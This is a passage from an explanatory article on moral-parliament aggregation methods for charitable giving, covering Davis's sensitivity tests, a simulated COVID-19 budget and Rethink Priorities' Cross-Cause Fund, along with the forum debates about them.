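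Davis infers that someone who is uncertain about both the moral theories and the methods would probably not strongly favour any of the three causes. If that person averages the methods' budgets, this conclusion follows almost automatically. For example, if three methods each give everything to a different cause, the average gives each cause a third, even though none of the methods produces that budget. Davis takes his results as a reason to diversify but leaves a full defence of diversification for another time.

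### What one more project can do

When Davis added the tenth project to the consequentialist parliament, the Borda result changed substantially, while the other methods' results changed only slightly. Adding projects can change which of the existing ones wins a Borda vote, as the A, B, C case showed, and adding just one can be enough.

Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a view that ranks project X above project Y, and 40% in a view that ranks Y above X. Under the Borda rule, first place earns one point and second place none, so X beats Y by 0.6 to 0.4. Then a third project, Z, is added. The first view ranks the three X, Y, Z, and the second ranks them Y, Z, X. First place now earns two points, second place one and third place none. X gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, Y gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and Z gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Y wins, although both views still rank X and Y as they did before. The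 second view places Z between Y and X, and the Borda rule counts that wider gap as a stronger preference for Y.

Other methods are less sensitive to adding a project. In this example, X still has 60% of the first choices, so it wins under both My Favorite Theory and ranked choice voting. Under MEC with constant returns and fixed scores, a new project can win the money itself, but it cannot make Y beat X.

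Davis warns in his summary that small changes to the list of projects "can radically change the outputs", but in the main text he limits this claim to some methods. The narrower claim fits his results better. Those results are more credible because he did not choose the tenth project for its expected effect, and he highlighted the consequentialist runs for their importance to many effective altruists, not for the size of their changes. He suspects that other additions would have larger effects, but testing one extra project is not enough to establish how often such reversals happen. Because the Borda winner takes the whole budget, a small change in points can move all the money.

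### Choices inside the methods

Part of the disagreement comes from settings within a method. In the tool's approval voting, a worldview approves a budget that comes close enough to its ideal, and Davis points out that there is no natural place to set that threshold. For bargaining, he asks whether a theory that demands nearly all the money should be treated like a coalition partner driving a hard bargain or like a terrorist group that real parliaments would exclude.

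MEC has a further problem, which Davis takes from the philosopher Baker. Suppose someone has 10% credence in contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject it. They should probably also give some credence to an amplified version that makes the same recommendations but holds that everything matters 100,000 times as much. Under MEC, an amplified version with only 0.1% credence would have a thousand times the influence of the ordinary one. The tool's weights normally run from 0 to 1, which keeps most such theories out, but this does not show that they deserve no credence.

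Diminishing returns are another such setting. Soon after the tool's release, a user was puzzled that MEC did not give the whole budget to one project, then noticed that the tool assumes diminishing returns by default. The user asked whether the assumption had any philosophical support and suggested that many results might be sensitive to such choices. In a footnote to its 2024 post, Rethink Priorities accepts that the assumption explains some of the spread across projects, but adds that the same general patterns hold without it.

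The setting for diminishing returns can divide the money among charities even when all the delegates agree. In the GiveWell parliament, every delegate used GiveWell's moral weights, so moral uncertainty could not have caused a split. MEC still gave about 18% of the money to Heifer International, which scored 826, while MiracleFeet, a charity that treats clubfoot, scored 1,299. If value rises with the square root of the money a charity receives, each charity's best share is proportional to the square of its score, which would give Heifer 18%. If value rises with the logarithm, the shares are proportional to the scores, and Heifer would get 22%, compared with nothing under constant returns.

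The reply in the footnote is still right about the broad contrast. Without diminishing returns, MEC would fund only one project in the effective altruist parliament, barring a tie, instead of both shrimp welfare and AI risk. The Moral Marketplace would still divide the money as long as different worldviews had different favourites. The two methods would therefore differ more, though each would probably fund fewer projects.

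Whether to leave the setting on is mainly a factual question about the size of the budget. A few hundred dollars will hardly change what a large charity can do with its next dollar, so constant returns are a good approximation for most individual donors. But a foundation giving away millions may use up a charity's best opportunities.

### Facts, moral views or methods

The 2024 post concludes that, given the worldviews popular among effective altruists, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral uncertainty. Davis says that methods may matter more than ethical theories, particularly for people with low credence in each of many theories. Both claims could be true, since the post compares facts with moral views and Davis compares methods with moral views. Neither compares facts with methods, and Davis's main result holds the facts fixed.

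Rethink Priorities supports its claim by changing its assumptions about the projects. With a large enough scale, even Artists without Borders comes first under every worldview except negative utilitarianism. If the Cassandra Fund has no downsides and a 10% chance of success, it comes first under about half the worldviews even at a fairly modest scale. These examples show that facts can override moral disagreement. How much the method matters also depends on the facts, because most methods will fund a project that comes first under nearly all the worldviews.

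Neither text measures how much of the variation in budgets each input explains. Doing so would require varying all the inputs together over plausible ranges and calculating how much each contributed, and the answer would depend heavily on the ranges chosen. In the example with five worldviews, doubling the fund's scale raises its average only to 6.4, so MEC still selects the rival at 10, but a tenfold increase would change the choice. Testing only one of these increases would give a misleading picture of how much scale matters to MEC. Likewise, comparing only the Moral Marketplace with Nash bargaining in the effective altruist parliament would suggest that the choice of method hardly matters.

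The tests also cannot show how far the methods would disagree about real charities, because the projects are invented and their default scales partly reflect what seemed intuitive to the builders. Davis notes that the list contains only projects that look promising under at least some of the worldviews. Such a list leaves more for the method to decide than a random sample of charities would. The choice of method matters much less when charities pursue the same goal. Davis argues in *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy* that a charity that saves fewer lives for the same money is still the worse choice, and gives the example that the Against Malaria Foundation remains better than United to Beat Malaria for saving lives with mosquito nets.

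### Replies to Davis

Some donors say they have no moral uncertainty. One reader who commented on the forum version of Davis's article put 100% credence in total hedonistic utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain. The choice of method matters little when the parliament has only one worldview, but this reader was still very unsure where to give. He estimated that GiveWell's top charities affect the welfare of soil nematodes, mites and springtails 87,600 times as much as they affect human welfare. His best guess was that these animals have bad lives, but he put the probability at only 55% to 59%. If their lives are good, he would consider saving human lives harmful.

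This supports the claim that facts can matter at least as much as moral views, but it doesn't refute Davis, who thinks nobody should be so confident in one theory. Another commenter, Nick, similarly argued that even a little credence in another theory might lead the reader almost to disregard nematodes. That depends on the method. Under MEC, the enormous estimated effects on nematodes could dominate, whereas the Moral Marketplace would allocate part of the budget according to the other theory.

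A commenter called Lukas objected to the idea that confidence on disputed moral questions must be unwise. He is a moral anti-realist, meaning he denies that there are moral truths independent of what people value. He thinks someone who has considered carefully whether it is good to create happy people may reasonably reach a firm conviction, even though others disagree and no evidence settles the question. The tool's results would matter less to that person, because fewer worldviews would need seats.

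Davis replied that anti-realism is itself a philosophical claim with weak evidence behind it, so it should not be treated as obviously true. He added that aggregation could help people look for the right answer under uncertainty if there are moral truths, and that people with different values may still need it to settle disputes if there are none. Lukas agreed that bargaining works well for reaching compromises between people, but maintained that an individual may need it less.

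## Using the tool for shared decisions and shared money

### One uncertain person or many people

A moral parliament can represent one person's doubts or a group's disagreements, and Clatterbuck recommends the tool for both. It can also represent a group whose members are uncertain. If one participant is torn equally between two worldviews, Clatterbuck and colleagues would give that person one delegate for each worldview and give everyone else two delegates as well, so that nobody gains influence by being unsure.

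Ten people who each have 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in libertarianism produce the same parliament as nine convinced utilitarians and one convinced libertarian. If the method gives the whole budget to the utilitarians' favourite project, everyone in the first group gets the project favoured by the view they find most plausible. In the second group, the libertarian gets nothing and can reasonably ask whether the rule was fair. That question doesn't arise in the first group, where the losing side is a theory rather than a person.

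A fallback for bargaining is also easier to set between people than between theories, because donors who pool their money could take it back if they failed to agree. Their natural fallback is a Moral Marketplace in which each donor's share matches their contribution. Citizens who share a public budget have no share of their own to withdraw, so they would have to agree on a fallback before they could bargain.

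### Six worldviews and a COVID-19 budget

Governments that want the public's help with spending decisions often bring together a small representative group, brief its members and ask for recommendations. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that these meetings are expensive, that people who already have outsized influence may dominate them, and that the recommendations may be too specific to reuse. They propose modelling each participant's general moral outlook once, having experts judge what the projects would achieve, and simulating the deliberation.

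In the first test, a local government has a federal grant to fight COVID-19. It can fund air filtration in schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antivirals for hospitals, research on a better vaccine, or outreach to increase the use of existing vaccines. Six invented participants have equal numbers of seats. Four hold the Social Engineer, Rule of Rescue, Utilitarian and Libertarian worldviews. The fifth, who holds the Capabilities worldview, wants everyone to have the freedoms and resources they need to flourish, and the sixth wants to redress past inequalities in healthcare.

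| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| MEC | Vaccine research only |
| Borda voting | Vaccine outreach only |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and outreach, with only half the voters approving |
| Moral Marketplace | One third each to research and outreach, one sixth each to antivirals and air filtration |
| Maximin | A very even split across the projects |
| My Favorite Theory | No result, because the worldviews tied |

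The Marketplace fractions in the table follow from the paper's published weights, which also explain why MEC and Borda disagree. Research averages 0.22 and outreach 0.20. Two worldviews, Utilitarian and Social Engineer, account for three-quarters of research's total, while it scores almost zero under Rule of Rescue. Outreach has broader support, since it ranks third or higher under every worldview.

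MEC's choice also depends on using the raw scores. Rescaling each worldview's scores so that its favourite project gets 1 makes MEC pick outreach instead. A health department that adopted MEC would still have to decide whether to rescale, and that decision would determine which project got the whole grant.

Two details of the paper fit the published weights less well. Mask mandates get no money in the Marketplace because no worldview ranks them first. Clatterbuck and colleagues explain the result by saying that no worldview assigns them much utility, but the Utilitarian scores them at 0.61, just behind research at 0.67. Also, with constant returns, maximin would give about 64% to outreach, 21% to research and 15% to antivirals, so the paper's very even split probably reflects another setting, such as diminishing returns.

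Adding more Social Engineers and Utilitarians makes nearly all the methods favour vaccine research. The bargaining methods respond less, because minority worldviews keep control of part of the budget.

Clatterbuck and colleagues then applied the same six worldviews to two other problems, maternal health and global health, without asking the participants anything new. In the maternal health case, campaigns against child marriage perform only slightly better than campaigns to keep girls in school, yet several methods tend to fund only the campaigns against child marriage unless returns diminish. A small change in the experts' judgements could reverse that result.

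### Finding out what people value and what they find fair

A real healthcare parliament would need the views of real participants. They could choose from a list of established moral theories, but many people don't know these theories, and the list would miss unusual combinations of views. They could also set the weights themselves, or talk to an expert or a language model that matches them to a worldview.

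The most common approach in similar projects is to show people pairs of options and infer their values from their choices. Researchers have used it to design rules for distributing donated food, matching kidney donors with patients, and deciding whom a self-driving car should protect. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues in which models inferred from such choices predicted people's later choices better than models the people had specified themselves, and the participants preferred the inferred models. However, those choices concerned one kind of decision, and comparisons that reveal a general moral outlook may be much harder to design.

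Even an accurate model of someone's values could recommend a project they oppose. One reason is that people may prioritise children in healthcare but adults in political rights, so a single set of weights would misrepresent them. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether a democratic process should then follow the person's stated values or their judgement about the project.

They also leave open which aggregation method to use, and suggest asking participants. A survey could show which method people consider fairest and which gives a decision the most democratic legitimacy. Participants could also rank the budgets without knowing which method produced each one, since someone might like a method in the abstract but dislike what it funds.

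Organisations already combine stakeholders' values without such a survey. GiveWell bases its moral weights for deaths at different ages 60% on donors' responses, 10% on 2018 weights that stand in for its staff's views, and 30% on the years of life lost. Rethink Priorities offers the tool for trying other methods of combining such views, and warns that some methods, such as taking the median response, may fail to represent everyone concerned.

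### A fund that averages the methods

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a similar approach to distribute real donations. It pools donors' money and divides it among other funds that work on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. The eight initial recipients included GiveWell's All Grants Fund, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund.

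The model behind it has 14 worldviews, each with its own credence. Unlike the worldviews in the 2024 tool, these include some beliefs about facts, such as how likely an animal is to be sentient. They also differ in how they treat risk and the distant future. Five of them, with a combined credence of 30%, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away.

The model also assigns a credence to each aggregation method. Rethink Priorities used nine methods at launch and now uses six. Each method divides the whole budget, and the fund follows the credence-weighted average of the results. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* advises against giving any single method more than 50% credence. Its *Frequently asked questions* adds that the fund prioritizes bargaining methods, such as Nash bargaining, to stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

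The calculation assumes a budget of $200 million and allocates it in 100 steps of $2 million. At each step, a method gives the money to whichever funds currently look best, and the model then lowers the estimated value of further donations to those funds. The resulting percentages apply to every donation, however small.

Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, only about a third of one step. A donor with $700,000 would have less reason to diversify than one with $200 million. Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of the giving of a "megadonor" whose total is large enough for diminishing returns to matter. This is reasonable if other donors will supply most of the $200 million in similar proportions. Otherwise, some of the money goes to funds that the model would support only after better ones had received more.

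Animal welfare gets a relatively large share. One commenter on the launch post put it at 46%, and another put the EA Animal Welfare Fund's part at 13%. Rethink Priorities explains that many worldviews give animals substantial weight, that some projects help large numbers of them cheaply, and that the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The share is limited by diminishing returns and by worldviews that give animals little weight or value the distant future.

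Donors who disagree with the inputs can try their own in the Donor Compass, a short quiz that runs a version of the same model. Its advanced mode lets them choose or combine aggregation methods. But Rethink Priorities' team, not its donors, sets the worldviews, methods and credences for the fund itself, although people who give more than $500,000 can submit a preferred allocation.

### A dispute about who built the model

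Soon after the launch, a commenter called Nick objected to the makeup of the research team. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests and earlier work, and reported that they leaned heavily towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. He wrote that half of the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare work and that nobody seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought the work was impressive, but argued that researchers' backgrounds matter in a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions.

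Davis answered that he knew of no unbiased organisation in effective altruism, including his own, and that publishing the assumptions was the best protection against bias. He said that the researchers on Nick's list were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher. Davis chose the aggregation methods himself. His background includes starting a global health charity, managing an animal welfare fund and supporting many AI projects. He asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong.

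Specific criticism has helped correct factual errors. After the first distribution, a reader asked Rethink Priorities how it had estimated that one charity's campaigns helped between 3.6 and 22 chickens per dollar. While checking, a researcher found a typo and corrected the upper figure to 29. The weight on an aggregation method is much harder to correct this way, because no calculation or observation would show that 20% should have been 30%. This makes Nick's question about who makes such choices hard to avoid, even if counting researchers' past projects is a crude way to answer it.

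The credences in moral theories raise the same problem. Another commenter, Benton, wrote that his credence in consequentialism was far below the 60% in the fund's inputs, and that the model left out the theory he preferred. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, all of which manage funds that the Cross-Cause Fund supports. Rethink Priorities discloses these grants and says it assesses every recipient independently.

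### Agreeing on a parliament without agreeing on a method

These cases support a broader argument about groups that want to settle moral disagreements through a parliament:

1. The aggregation method can decide the outcome.
2. No method has general acceptance as the right one.
3. People who can foresee the outcomes will fight over the method.

If all three are true, a group that agrees to hold a parliament still has much of its dispute ahead of it.

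The COVID-19 results and Davis's 2025 tests support the first premise. In Davis's tests, the same beliefs could favour any of three causes. The premise doesn't hold in the global health case, where several of the healthcare worldviews favour the malaria projects, so both voting and bargaining give malaria most or all of the money. On the second premise, Rethink Priorities says there is "no settled answer", after reviewing the literature and commissioning a report from Lloyd.

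The premise about foresight is easier to challenge. A group could choose its method before knowing which projects it will consider. Its members might then judge the methods by fairness, because they couldn't tell which one would serve them best.

The healthcare figures suggest that this would only partly work. With constant returns, the published weights imply that MEC gives the Utilitarian its first choice in all three problems: vaccine research, emergency obstetric care and malaria treatment for adults. Capabilities and Libertarian never get theirs. The Utilitarian gives full weight to most categories, which tends to raise its scores and therefore its influence under MEC. A utilitarian could predict this advantage before seeing any of the projects.

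Davis argues that it is often hard to tell how changing an input will affect the fund's budget, which makes it harder for anyone to tilt the result, even unconsciously. This is true of many inputs to a complicated model, but the Donor Compass lets anyone switch methods and see what happens. This helps critics find errors, and it also helps people with a stake in the outcome find a method that favors them.

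A group might choose the method that most people find fair, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) provides some evidence about which method that is. It compared two ways of combining the preferences of different groups. The first selects the option with the largest sum of the groups' scores, much as MEC does with equal seats. The second selects the option with the largest product, as in Nash bargaining. If one option gives two groups scores of 10 and 1 and another gives each of them 5, the first option has the larger sum (11 against 10) and the second has the larger product (25 against 10). People strongly preferred the compromises that the product method selects.

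This gives a group a reason to favour Nash bargaining that doesn't depend on any particular project. But the study compared only two of the many possible rules, and people might judge the tool's version of Nash bargaining differently because it starts from the Marketplace split. A utilitarian who expects to lose from the change could also reply that popularity doesn't make a rule right. Unlike members of a real parliament, participants in an experiment don't have a budget at stake.

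Averaging the methods, as the Cross-Cause Fund does, lowers the stakes because no single method determines how all the money is spent. It also shifts the dispute to how much weight each method should get. If the local government in the COVID-19 case gave MEC and Borda equal weight, research and outreach would each get half the grant. Each percentage point of weight shifted from Borda to MEC would then move 1% of the grant from outreach to research, so supporters of each project would know which method to push for.

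The budget also depends on which methods are included. If every method has equal weight, including both the Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining gives extra influence to the answer they often share. Removing a method also changes the budget, unless its weight goes to others that recommend the same split. But a dispute over percentages may be easier to settle than one over a single winner, because the two sides can agree on a figure between their own.

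Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, points out that a decision model that ignores how to combine moral views still makes an implicit choice about it. Similarly, a committee that argues until its chair ends the discussion is using a method, though probably not one its members would endorse.

How much agreement a group needs depends partly on whether people can leave. Donors who dislike Davis's choice of methods can give elsewhere, so the Cross-Cause Fund can operate without their consent. Residents who dislike how a health department divides a grant can't opt out, so they have a stronger claim to a say in the method.

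### What simulated delegates leave out

The tool's delegates have fixed moral views. In a real meeting, someone who favours vaccine research might hear from a nurse about patients who can't get antivirals, and come to care more about people in immediate danger. Simulation prevents confident speakers from dominating the discussion, but it also removes the chance to persuade anyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues present the tool as a supplement to human deliberation, not a full replacement.

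The delegates also don't choose which projects they consider, and under some methods adding a project can change which of the others wins. The Cross-Cause Fund's first list partly reflected the decisions that Rethink Priorities expected its early users to face. It left out climate change and democracy, which the organisation is considering for later versions. Delegates who cared most about the climate therefore couldn't have directed money to a climate fund, even if they held half the seats.

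Real participants might also exaggerate. In the A, B, C case, MEC funds C, which has an average score of 26.4. If worldview 1's delegates report a score of 100 for A instead of 10, A's average rises to 40 and it gets the whole budget. Worldview 3 could respond by reporting 1,000 for C. A cap on scores would stop the escalation, but if everyone then gave their favourite the maximum and the other projects zero, MEC would fund the largest group's favourite. Under maximin, delegates can instead gain by pretending that almost nothing satisfies them. The Moral Marketplace with constant returns gives them no reason to lie, since they do best by spending their share on the project they prefer.

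The healthcare version makes exaggeration harder, because experts supply the facts about each project and participants set only their own weights, from 0 to 1, but it doesn't prevent it. Suppose the Libertarian, who gives general well-being a weight of 0.2, claims a weight of 1. The average score for vaccine outreach rises from 0.20 to 0.26, while the score for research rises only from 0.22 to 0.24. MEC then moves the entire grant to outreach, which the Libertarian preferred from the start. Inferring the weights from dozens of paired choices would make this exaggeration harder to plan, though a participant who understood the method could still try to answer as someone with different values would.
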